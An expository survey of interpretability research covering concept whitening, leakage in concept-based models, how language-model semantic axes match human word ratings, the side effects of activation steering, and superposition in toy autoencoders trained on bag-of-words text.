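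In a convolutional network, each channel is a map with one value for each position in the image. The module whitens the channels position by position. To get a single concept activation from a map, it takes the largest value in each small region and averages the results.

### What whitening does to similarity

Suppose a layer has two channels with covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The channels mostly rise and fall together, so the variance is 1.8 along the shared direction (1, 1)/√2 and 0.2 along the difference direction (1, −1)/√2. Chen and colleagues use ZCA whitening, which divides each of these components by its standard deviation. This multiplies the shared component by 1/√1.8, or about 0.75, and the difference component by 1/√0.2, or about 2.24, so the difference triples relative to the shared component.

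Suppose the average bus is at (1, 0.5) and the average car is at (0.5, 1), measured from the mean of all images. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, because the part they share as vehicles is larger than the part that distinguishes them. Whitening moves them to (1.12, 0) and (0, 1.12), which reduces their cosine similarity to 0.

Whitening does not do this to every pair. Two vectors equally far on either side of the shared direction with a cosine of 0.98 would still have a cosine of 0.83 afterwards. The perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would end up with a cosine of −0.8. Whitening discounts the kinds of similarity that are common across the dataset, which is equivalent to measuring angles with a different inner product. Whether the vectors for buses and cars are still similar afterwards therefore depends on which other images are in the dataset.

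Whitening is invertible as long as every direction has some variance, so it preserves the information that buses and cars are both vehicles. A later layer can recover the shared component by adding the two coordinates. But whitening scales up the directions with the least variance, and these may contain mostly noise.

The rotation then makes the concept axes perpendicular, even if the concepts themselves are not. Suppose that after whitening, the average activations for two varieties of apple, Fuji and Melrose, have length 1 and are 30 degrees apart. The best perpendicular axes lie 30 degrees outside them, one on each side, as in symmetric orthogonalisation. The average Fuji then scores 0.87 on its own axis and 0.5 on the Melrose axis, so the concept activations still overlap even though the axes are perpendicular.

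### Accuracy and similarity in the scene classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested four well-known architectures on Places365, aligning three randomly chosen concepts in each run. Whitening changed top-1 accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. The largest loss was in ResNet18, an 18-layer network, which went from 54.5% to 53.9%. Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine lowered its accuracy by less than another half a point. Whitening the whole layer therefore had little effect on accuracy, but a layer can have 512 channels, and the experiments did not test how accuracy would change if hundreds of its axes were assigned to named concepts.

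To measure similarity, they aligned seven concepts at once in ResNet18 and, for each pair of concepts, averaged the cosine similarity between images of one and images of the other. They then divided that average by the geometric mean of the two concepts' within-concept similarities.

| Layer | Mean similarity between concepts | Ratio to within-concept similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.74 | 0.94 |
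| Batch normalisation, with an extra loss for classifying the concepts | about 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The fall from 0.74 to 0.05 overstates the improvement in separation. Dividing the first column by the second suggests that similarity within concepts also fell, from roughly 0.8 to 0.15, so the network's representations of two pictures of beds are also much less alike than before. The ratio accounts for this, and it still fell by more than half.

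The middle row is a control, in which training the network to classify the concepts hardly separated them. Chen and colleagues conclude that whitening is necessary. One could also conclude that a network can distinguish concepts without making them orthogonal.

The main reported advantage is that the concepts are easier to read. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of the concept scores higher on its axis than a randomly chosen image of something else. In the 16th layer, the whitened axes scored 0.99 for "airplane", 0.97 for "person" and 0.91 for "bed". Across 14 concepts, they generally did better than vectors fitted to an ordinary network after training. But the comparison may favour whitening, because the fitted vectors were trained to distinguish a cropped object from whole scenes and then tested on distinguishing it from other cropped objects.

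### When the concepts are related

Chen and colleagues count low similarity between concepts as success. This makes sense for airplanes and beds, but less for buses and cars, which are alike. They trained axes for buses, cars, sinks, wine glasses and three other objects, and the images with the highest scores on the bus and car axes showed the right vehicle. The axes therefore distinguish buses from cars, but this result doesn't show whether the network still represents a bus as more like a car than like a wine glass.

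Whitening also creates a problem for concepts that occur together, because two uncorrelated axes cannot both perfectly measure correlated concepts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strong for pairs such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest grouping concepts into broad topics and allowing correlation within topics but not between them. Buses and cars could then share a "vehicles" subspace orthogonal to a "furniture" subspace.

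Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, examined how whitening handles related concepts. They trained whitened networks on 9,173 agricultural images in 21 classes and plotted the activations in two dimensions. With plain whitening, each class formed its own cluster, but the clusters for Golden, Fuji and Melrose apples were scattered among those for other fruit, so the plot did not reflect the similarity between the apples. Plain whitening also failed to separate Fuji from Melrose apples. When the images were plotted using the axes for those two concepts, nearly all of them gathered in the Melrose corner.

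Their variant keeps the orthogonal axes but makes two changes. First, the rotation is also trained so that images of a parent class, such as "weed", score high on the axes of its subclasses, such as "snake weed". Second, an extra loss keeps sibling classes a minimum distance apart, but closer to each other than to their "cousins", the subclasses of a neighbouring parent. In the new plot, the three apples formed a group near the other fruit and far from the weeds. Accuracy was 69.5%, compared with about 69% for plain whitening. This difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, so preserving the hierarchy did not measurably reduce accuracy. However, Dai and colleagues did not make the same plot for an ordinary network, so it is unclear whether whitening scattered the apples or they were already scattered.

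Concepts with orthogonal axes can still appear together in an image. When Chen and colleagues arranged test images by their scores on the "bed" and "person" axes, most lay near the origin because they showed neither. A picture of a person in bed scored high on both. Beds and people are different things that can appear in the same picture, so two independent scores describe them well. But an apple cannot be both a Fuji and a Melrose, and separate scores for the two varieties do not directly express that both are apples.

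An axis may also measure something other than the concept it is named after. With the module in the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and the "bed" axis responded to warm colours. In that layer, a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed", and the order reversed only in deeper layers. Even in a deep layer, an axis can respond to things that usually appear with its concept. One photograph of a sunset rose in the "airplane" ranking as the module moved deeper, perhaps because the network was using sky to detect airplanes.

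### Information about other concepts remains

Whitening does not always separate concepts completely. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that the "is a 1" axis in a digit classifier can still contain plenty of information that distinguishes a 2 from a 3. Information in a concept's representation that goes beyond the concept itself is known as leakage.

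They trained a small whitened network to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned one of its eight axes with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left the other six free to represent other useful concepts, such as "is a 3". In most runs, only one of the two aligned axes had a high AUROC. They chose a run in which both AUROCs exceeded 0.9 and in which the correlations between axes and the similarity between concepts had fallen, so the network's concepts were pure by Chen and colleagues' criteria.

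Mahinpei and colleagues then trained a separate network to recognise each of the three digits from the output of a single axis. It was more than 95% accurate for every digit, whichever of the eight axes it used. Each digit makes up about a sixth of the images, so always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time, but every axis still contained a lot of information about every digit.

They give two causes. One is that the purity tests reduce each channel's map to a single number, while later layers receive the whole map. A map with one bright spot at the top has the same average as a map with the same spot at the bottom, but a later layer can use the position to distinguish two digits. Whitening does not prevent this, because it removes only correlations between different channels at the same position and does not limit what the pattern within one channel can encode.

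The other cause is that uncorrelated values can still depend on each other, like the two review scores in the earlier example. A nonlinear network can use that dependence.

Leakage also made the classifier's weights misleading. In the final layer, the "is a 1" axis had a weight of 0.874 and the "is a 2" axis had a weight of 0.056. Both digits matter equally for the task, but reading the weights as importance would suggest that the network barely used information about 2s. That information presumably reached the final layer through other axes.

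The same problem affects concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts and then predict the answer from that list. Mahinpei and colleagues trained one to recognise 4s and 5s, using images that contained neither, and then used its two outputs to predict whether a digit was odd or even. The outputs gave 69% accuracy, even though the true labels are always "no" and so are useless for this task. The model's probability for a 4 depends on how much the digit looks like a 4, which is a clue to which digit it is.

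One response is to penalise overlap during training without requiring exact orthogonality. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, added a loss that pushes the cosine between two images' activations towards 1 if the images have the same label for a concept, and towards 0 if their labels differ. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.1% on bird images, from 96.6% to 97.0% on animal images, and from 53.4% to 54.2% on cancer images, though the last gain was within the variation between runs. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou wanted to make the concepts less dependent on one another, but their loss compares images that have a concept with images that lack it, so it does not directly make the directions of two different concepts orthogonal.

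### Is leakage always bad?

Not all information about other concepts is leakage. Birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, so even a perfect "grey wings" reading would help predict the tail. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore compare each learned concept with its true label. Leakage between concepts i and j occurs when

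I(Ĉi; Cj) > I(Ci; Cj),

where C is a true label, Ĉ is the learned representation, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) uses the same kind of baseline for its impurity score. By this standard, the "grey wings" representation should be as informative about tails as the true label is, which may be well above zero.

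Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage beyond this baseline makes a model unsafe to correct. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy features such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. The model may then learn to encode clues about the spread in its value for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would also overwrite these clues, so the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade. The paper's leakage scores strongly predicted how well different models performed after people corrected their concepts.

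Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is benign and even necessary. People rarely label every concept that a task requires. If nobody has labelled "scales", a model can identify reptiles reliably only if information about scales reaches the final prediction by some other route. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

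- **Sufficiency:** the representation contains the information that the task needs and the labelled concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** the information about each labelled concept stays in an identifiable component, so that someone can correct it without disturbing the rest.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises the model's errors when all the labelled concepts are set to their true values. This pushes the model to put only the missing information elsewhere. The loss directly promotes sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that localisation follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the supplied concept values is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere.

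The main evidence comes from a task with 200 bird species, for which the models had only 22 of the 112 available concepts. A strict bottleneck model, designed to prevent leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A leaky model, which had 500 extra unlabelled activations and was trained with the new loss, identified 73.3%. Both recognised the labelled concepts about equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.94. The leaky model also gave weight to similar concepts to the strict one. For an average species, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted activations were also in the strict model's top five, compared with 4.5 for two runs of the strict model and 2.0 for a leaky model trained without the new loss. Several leaky models also responded well to corrections when trained with the new loss, but barely responded without it.

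This is good evidence that a model can use information outside its labelled concepts and still respond sensibly to corrections. It does not show that the leakage in Mahinpei and colleagues' whitened network, where every axis contained information about all three digits, was harmless. The successful bird model had a separate place for the extra information. A whitened network also has unaligned axes that can hold such information, but whitening alone does not keep it there. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may cause problems when conditions change or help a model learn misleading shortcuts.

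The doctor would still not know why the leaky model recommended a treatment, because much of the reason might lie in the unlabelled activations. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with the same incomplete concepts could explain no more of the correct decision and would be less accurate. This argument is persuasive when accuracy matters most, but weaker when someone must be able to check every reason for a decision.

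### Using the relations between concepts

A good set of concept vectors should avoid unwanted overlap, but the vectors for related concepts should still be recognisably related. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) tested the second requirement for several kinds of concept vector, though not for concept whitening.

They found each concept's three nearest neighbours among the vectors, then checked whether these matched the concepts with the most similar effects on the predicted species, and whether a second training run produced the same neighbours. As a benchmark, they represented each concept by its list of labels, with a 1 for every image that has the concept and a 0 for every image that lacks it, so concepts that often occur together have similar vectors. The table gives the average share of neighbours that matched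 for the 112 bird concepts.

| Source of the concept vectors | Match with effects on species | Match between training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vectors (linear classifier weights) | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Concept embedding model (a learned vector per concept) | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Concept2Vec (trained on which concepts occur together) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| The labels themselves | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Neighbours chosen at random would match at a rate of about 0.03, so the first two methods gave almost entirely different relations from run to run. The labels in the last column automatically get a perfect score because they involve no training.

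The networks may have represented the relations despite the low scores. Classifier weights are read directions, which can differ widely even for related concepts. Raman and colleagues also fitted each activation vector against three randomly chosen reference concepts, which may account for some of the instability. Neither point applies to the embedding model, which did badly even on an easy test with coloured digits. In that test, a given digit always had the same colour, so the digit and its colour should have been each other's nearest neighbours, but this failed for 13% of the concepts.

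Raman and colleagues then used the relations to fill in concepts that an expert leaves out. If the expert confirms from a photograph that a bird's wings and body are grey but says nothing about its tail, their method fills in the tail from the most similar concepts that the expert did supply. When the similarities came from the labels, this improved the accuracy of species identification for experts who supplied between 20% and 80% of the concept groups. A model trained for 50 passes through the data with this help did better than one trained for 100 passes without it. When the similarities came from the activation vectors or the embedding model, the method reduced accuracy by up to 10%.

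The similarities that helped were based on which concepts occur together, not on similarity in meaning. Cows and grass would count as related, which helps in guessing a missing label but does little to describe what a cow is. Concept whitening's axes could not supply either kind of similarity, because every pair has a cosine of exactly zero. "Grey wings" is no closer to "grey tail" than to "yellow beak". Someone who wanted both separate axes and these relations would have to take the relations from elsewhere, such as the labels or the scores that images of one concept get on another's axis.

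## How language models place related meanings: 32 semantic scales compared with human ratings

Perpendicular axes like those of concept whitening may distort the relations between concepts. Checking this requires an independent measure of how similar the concepts are. Psychologists have collected such measurements since the 1950s by asking people to rate words. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) compared these ratings with directions inside language models. They measured the overlap between directions instead of trying to remove it, and tested whether people's associations overlap in the same way.

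### The survey

In a semantic differential survey, people rate a word such as "army" on scales between two opposites, such as soft–hard or fast–slow. Ratings on different scales tend to be correlated. For example, people who call something soft also tend to call it kind. Researchers have repeatedly found that three dimensions capture most of the variation: Evaluation (good or bad), Potency (strong or weak) and Activity (active or passive).

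Kozlowski and Boutyline used a recent survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population. The survey reused 360 words and 20 scales from a 1958 study and added 16 scales to cover more social attributes, such as free–unfree. Each person rated only some of the words, so an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped four scales that nearly duplicated others, which left 32. They measured the similarity of two scales by correlating their average ratings across the 360 words.

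### From antonyms to axes

To find a model's vector for a word, they put the word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it. They averaged the activations over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each prompt, then averaged the four results. To build an axis, they chose ten pairs of antonyms, such as good–bad and great–terrible, and found a vector for each word in the same way. The axis is the average difference,

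a = (1/10) Σ (p_j − n_j),

where p_j and n_j are the vectors for the positive and negative words of pair j. Projecting "army" onto the soft–hard axis gives a number to compare with the average human rating. Grand, Blank and colleagues, in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, had earlier placed word embeddings along lines such as small–big.

The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. The vectors come from layer 8 of the smaller model and layer 40 of the larger one, about 30% and 50% of the way through. Kozlowski and Boutyline chose these layers because preliminary tests showed clear semantic structure there, so other layers may match the ratings less well. Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters, gave similar results.

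### How closely the models match the ratings

The words' projections correlated with the human ratings on every scale. The weakest correlations were above 0.3 and the strongest were above 0.8. Correlations were slightly higher in the small model.

The relations between scales also matched. If people's ratings on two scales correlated strongly, the projections onto the two axes usually did too, and the axes themselves had a high cosine similarity. The last two measures can differ. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the words' vectors, then projections onto axes u and v have the correlation

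uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

This equals the cosine of u and v if the words vary equally in every direction, but generally not otherwise. So the agreement between cosines and survey correlations is the more direct evidence that the axes themselves overlap.

Kozlowski and Boutyline then applied PCA, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation. The first three components explained more than 45% of the variance of the 32 axes in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. If the axes were orthogonal, three components would explain 3/32, or 9.4%.

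Many small overlaps between axes can produce figures like these, even if no two axes are close together. If every pair of 32 unit-length axes had a cosine of 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees, the first component would explain (1 + 31 × 0.2)/32, or 22.5%.

The three-dimensional space from each model closely matched the one from the survey. The first component was Evaluation in both cases, but the second and third components corresponded less well. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found something similar for emotions. The first component of 171 emotion vectors correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, and the second at 0.67 with ratings of arousal. The match for arousal disappeared when the components were based only on the 45 emotions that people had rated.

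The cosines could still reflect either how the model stores the concepts or which words define the axes, as in the email example. If the words at the "beautiful" end of an axis are also pleasant, their average difference from the "ugly" words will include some goodness, even if the model stores beauty and goodness at right angles. Regressing the 360 word vectors on all 32 human ratings together would help separate each scale's effect from the others, but the estimates would be noisy because the ratings are strongly correlated and there are only 360 words.

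### The same structure in token embeddings

A model first looks up a fixed vector for each token. An earlier study of these vectors, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), compared three Gemma 3 models with the same survey, using 301 words and 28 scales. The correlations between the vectors' projections onto the scales and the human ratings were between 0.3 and 0.7.

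In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, and many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Across all pairs, the cosines correlated at 0.76 with the survey correlations. The correlations between the words' projections matched the survey better, at 0.82, but the match fell to 0.73 when the projections included the model's whole vocabulary. Much of the structure therefore exists before the model has processed any context.

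The first three components explained between 40% and 55% of the variance in the projections. The first was again Evaluation and the third roughly Activity. But the second was more like vibrancy than Potency, with "plain" and "slow" at one end and "spicy" and "fiery" at the other.

### Does moving a word along one axis move it along others?

To find out whether these overlaps affect behaviour, Kozlowski and Boutyline steered the models. In one example, the prompt asks whether the model associates "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", and the model's reply begins "I find piano to be more". The relative probabilities of "soft" and "hard" as the next word give a baseline. They then repeat the prompt while changing the activations w at the positions of the word "piano" to

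w′ = w + 0.33 ‖w‖ f,

where f is the beautiful–ugly axis scaled to length one. The added vector is a third as long as the original activations. The spillover is the change in the probability of "soft". They changed only the positions of "piano" so that the intervention would affect the answer through the meaning of the word and not by directly promoting "soft" as the next token. They tested every pair of axes in both directions and averaged over the words.

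Spillover grew with the cosine between the two axes, and its direction usually matched the cosine's sign. The 2025 study had found the same pattern after changing token embeddings. In the smallest Gemma model, spillover for the closest pairs averaged about 10 percentage points.

The cosines alone could not predict this spillover. Overlapping axes would cause none if the models' later layers read concepts with dual directions, as in the second email example, and the estimated axes were correct. So either the later layers pick up some of the overlap, or the estimated axes contain more than one concept.

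Both spillover and the intended effect were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering along an axis changed answers on that axis about a tenth as much as in the small model. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore caution that the weak spillover mostly reflects resistance to steering and does not show that the concepts are more independent in the large model. The ratio of spillover to intended effect is a fairer comparison. Small changes in probability can also be misleading. In the smallest Qwen3 model, many spillovers looked close to zero because the baseline probabilities were already near 0 or 1. They no longer clustered near zero when measured as changes in log-odds.

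### Where the cosine stops predicting spillover

The rule works less well for more complicated behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and empathy, in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They steered each model towards one behaviour at a time while it wrote whole replies, and another model scored each reply on all 67. The cosine explained 19% of the variation in side effects in the Qwen model, but only 6% and 1% in the Gemma models. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%.

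One problem is that a cosine is the same in both directions, while the side effects of steering may differ. Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, between 18% and 26% had effects with opposite signs, and no symmetric measure of similarity can predict both effects in such a pair.

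Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by treating reading and writing separately. They add a steering vector v at one layer. They used ordinary text to learn a linear map W from that layer to a later one, and a read direction r for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted side effect is r · Wv. For the tenth of side effects predicted to be strongest, this method got the direction of the effect right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

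Ong and colleagues' results are compatible with Kozlowski and Boutyline's, because a whole reply can change in more ways than a one-word judgement about "piano". In Ong and colleagues' experiments, a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Steering towards either of two behaviours can make replies longer even if their steering vectors are not similar. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) also found spillover among five traits, such as autonomy and persistence, even though no two steering vectors had a cosine above 0.086. A high cosine can still be a useful warning of side effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards "nervous" also made it more careless, though this effect was smaller than the increase in nervousness, and the vectors for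 the two traits correlated at 0.60.

For *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 used correlations between human personality traits to predict how training a model to show one trait would spill over to its other traits. The predictions were weak, correlating at only about 0.33 with the observed changes.

### Knowledge or prejudice?

The overlap may be part of what the model has learned. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that it may be a "feature" and not a "bug", drawing on a 1986 chapter in which Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued that overlapping representations let a network generalise. If kind and gentle things have similar representations, something learned about one can carry over to the other without separate training. Making the directions for kind and gentle orthogonal could break this link.

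However, the survey measures which ideas people associate, whether or not those associations are accurate or fair. A model that matched a population's ratings perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices. Kozlowski and Boutyline cite earlier work that used the angle between axes for gender and intelligence to trace how the association between the two changed over decades. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared word embeddings with surveys of beliefs about different kinds of people. On average, the biases in the embeddings closely matched the survey answers across 17 dimensions, although the match was much better for gender than for race.

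Some of the overlap may come from which words appear near each other in text. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this for emotions, using stories that convey an emotion such as desperation without naming it. Averaging fixed word vectors, without a language model, was enough to identify the emotions, even in stories on new topics. A story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest contains many words that often occur near "desperate". Such co-occurrence can reflect clichés as well as real knowledge.

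Agreement with human ratings is good evidence that the overlap is not just an accident of fitting many concepts into limited space, but it does not show which overlaps to keep. An association between beauty and goodness may help a model continue a fairy tale, but someone using the model to assess job applicants would want to remove it, perhaps by separating those two axes while leaving kind and gentle close together.

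### Using human similarity to measure distortion

The survey provides two tests of whether changing a model's directions distorts them. The first checks whether words still fall in the right places on each axis, and the second checks whether related axes are still related. If the second test uses cosines, orthogonal axes automatically fail it because the cosine between any two of them is zero. They may still pass the first test, and the relations between axes may survive as correlations between the words' projections.

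Both tests depend on how one asks about similarity. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models two tasks with the same 5,000 words. The models' answers matched the similarities in their activations much better when they chose which words were most alike than when they freely named associated words. The survey results could likewise depend on the choice of scales, and they describe Americans' associations specifically.

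Kozlowski and Boutyline did not make their 32 axes orthogonal, so we can't tell from their experiments what would be lost by doing so. The 2025 study came closer to testing this by whitening the token embeddings, as earlier researchers had done to reduce spillover. Whitening lowered the average correlation between projections and human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that human judgements draw on the overlap that whitening removes, but some of the drop may come from the noise it amplifies.

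*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) whitened the word vectors of seven models and found that this improved agreement with human judgements of word similarity in models whose vectors almost all pointed the same way. In GPT-2, for example, randomly chosen vectors had an average cosine of 0.997 before whitening. The result may differ from that for the semantic axes because subtracting antonyms already cancels any component that all words share, which leaves less for whitening to improve. Ono and colleagues also ran 70 tests for stereotypes, such as whether European-American names are closer to pleasant words than African-American names are. Whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in over 30% of them. Some associations became weaker and others stronger, so whitening is not a reliable way to remove prejudice.

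Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, used symmetric orthogonalisation on steering vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) had found that three components explained at least 93% of the variance of five such vectors in each of four models, though the minimum possible with five vectors is 60%. Bhandari and colleagues steered each trait up and down while another model rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the difference between the "up" and "down" ratings, averaged over the five traits. For spillover to other traits, the average ignores signs.

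| Model | Target trait: original vectors | Target trait: orthogonal vectors | Largest spillover: original vectors | Largest spillover: orthogonal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.08 | 3.14 | 3.08 | 2.86 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.40 | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.24 |

The largest spillover fell by only 7% in one model and 15% in the other, and remained about as large as the intended effect. The writing also got worse. Llama's fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when it was steered towards openness, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when it was steered away. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the shared components they removed were necessary for fluent writing.

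Some of the remaining spillover may not come from the steered models. The model that rated the replies presumably also associates traits with each other, and might score an anxious reply as less agreeable even if the reply was polite. In the steered models, changing the steering vectors leaves the later layers unchanged, so those layers can still respond to several traits at once.

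## Why correlated features end up close together: the bag-of-words experiments

The match with human ratings shows that related concepts overlap in language models, but it doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "mentions Christmas") than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then overlap, causing interference, in which reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Experiments on ordinary text in 2026 found that interference, which the standard account treated as noise, can also help.

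### The older account: spread out and filter

*Toy Models of Superposition* studied a very small network that compresses a list of feature values f into m activations and then reconstructs the list:

h = Wf, f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column w_i of W is the direction of feature i, and the network uses it to both write and read the feature. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. In the basic experiments, the features were independent.

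With five features and two dimensions, the arrangement of the features depended on how often they were active. When they were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

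Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze the smallest example of features stored in opposite directions. Two independent features share one dimension, h = f1 − f2, and each is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. ReLU(h) recovers f1 and ReLU(−h) recovers f2, unless both features are active, in which case h is 0 and neither is recovered. If p is 0.05, this happens for one input in 400, and the ReLU decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder cannot explain more than 50%, however rare the features are.

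On this account, training should push feature directions apart. The ReLU removes interference from negative overlaps, and a negative bias can remove interference from small positive ones.

The toy models also included features that always occur together, as fur, ears and eyes might in pictures of animals. Training gave these features perpendicular directions when there was room and adjacent ones when there wasn't. In the most crowded cases, the model represented two features only by their sum. In one network, two sets of ten correlated features shared ten dimensions. Each set formed a nearly perpendicular basis, so the overlaps were between features from different sets. Language models, by contrast, often place related concepts close together.

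### When interference carries the signal

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. The vocabulary was the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each of the 1,621,198 training samples is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This is called a "bag of words" because it ignores word order. The features are the words themselves, so the researchers knew exactly what the network had to represent, which they would not know for a language model.

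The reconstruction of one feature is

f̂_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i).

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, I_i.

To see how interference can help, leave out the ReLU and measure every feature from its average, which makes the offset unnecessary. The best linear network performs PCA: WᵀW projects the data onto the m directions with the most variance. Now suppose the covariance matrix of the features has rank m or less, which means that all the variation in the 10,000 values fits into m dimensions. The projection then leaves every sample unchanged, so f̂_i = f_i and

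I_i = (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i.

The squared length ‖w_i‖² is a diagonal entry of a projection matrix, so it lies between 0 and 1. The interference is therefore proportional to the feature's own value and supplies exactly the part of the reconstruction missing from the signal term.

For example, suppose the twelve months are spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, and in a text about time of year θ, each month's value is the cosine of the angle between θ and that month. A text about midwinter then has high values for December, January and February and low ones for June, July and August. All twelve values depend on two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, so the covariance has rank 2 and two dimensions are enough. The best linear network arranges the months in a circle, where neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87. Each month has a squared length of 1/6, so the signal term supplies a sixth of January's value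 and the other eleven months supply the rest.

This solution also needs smaller weights. Developers usually train language models with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. For a projection onto m dimensions, that sum is m. A network that relies on the ReLU to remove interference needs each direction to have a squared length of about 1, or the signal would be too weak, so its sum is about d, the number of features it stores. For the months, the sum is 2 with the projection and about 12 with the ReLU. For all 10,000 words in a layer of width 200, it is 200 with the projection and about 10,000 with the ReLU.

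The smaller weights are worth having only if the features share a lot of structure. If the 10,000 features were uncorrelated and equally variable, a projection onto 200 dimensions would keep 2% of their variance.

Real text lies in between. Most of the variation fits into relatively few dimensions, but the rest leaves a reconstruction error ε_i, so the interference becomes (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i − ε_i. A ReLU with a negative offset can remove some of this error, especially where it would make absent words seem present. The network can therefore use both methods at once. Prieto and colleagues do not have a general formula for when each one dominates.

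### "December" and "Christmas"

Interference is not only noise, because it can help the network reconstruct a word. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network gives it a value of about 0.2, although the correct value is 1. In real texts, words such as "December" and "Day" overlap with "Christmas" and raise its value. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas".

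The same overlap could produce a false positive for "Christmas" in a text that mentions only December. The negative offset and the ReLU suppress most such errors, but they also weaken "Christmas" when it appears in an unusual context. The circular arrangement of the months also helps, because their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel in a text that mentions all twelve.

Less frequent words depend even more on context. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the network explained more than half of the variance in real samples but recovered almost nothing when the word appeared alone. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, interference from words such as "barometric" improved recovery in every validation sample that contained "mbar".

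Correlated features in the earlier toy models either stayed apart or merged, whereas these words overlap and remain distinct. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the covariance. In the toy data, the difference between two paired features still carried a lot of variance, and a projection that discarded that difference would put both features at the same point. A word in real text is correlated with many others to different degrees, so it can share directions with several of them without coinciding with any. Shi and colleagues conclude that the arrangement depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective as well as on correlation.

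### What happens in a wider layer

If the overlap comes from compression, it should disappear as the layer gets wider. Prieto and colleagues first tested this with twelve artificial binary features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months. In layers with fewer than six dimensions, the network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network did. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs instead, which takes only one dimension per pair. With twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

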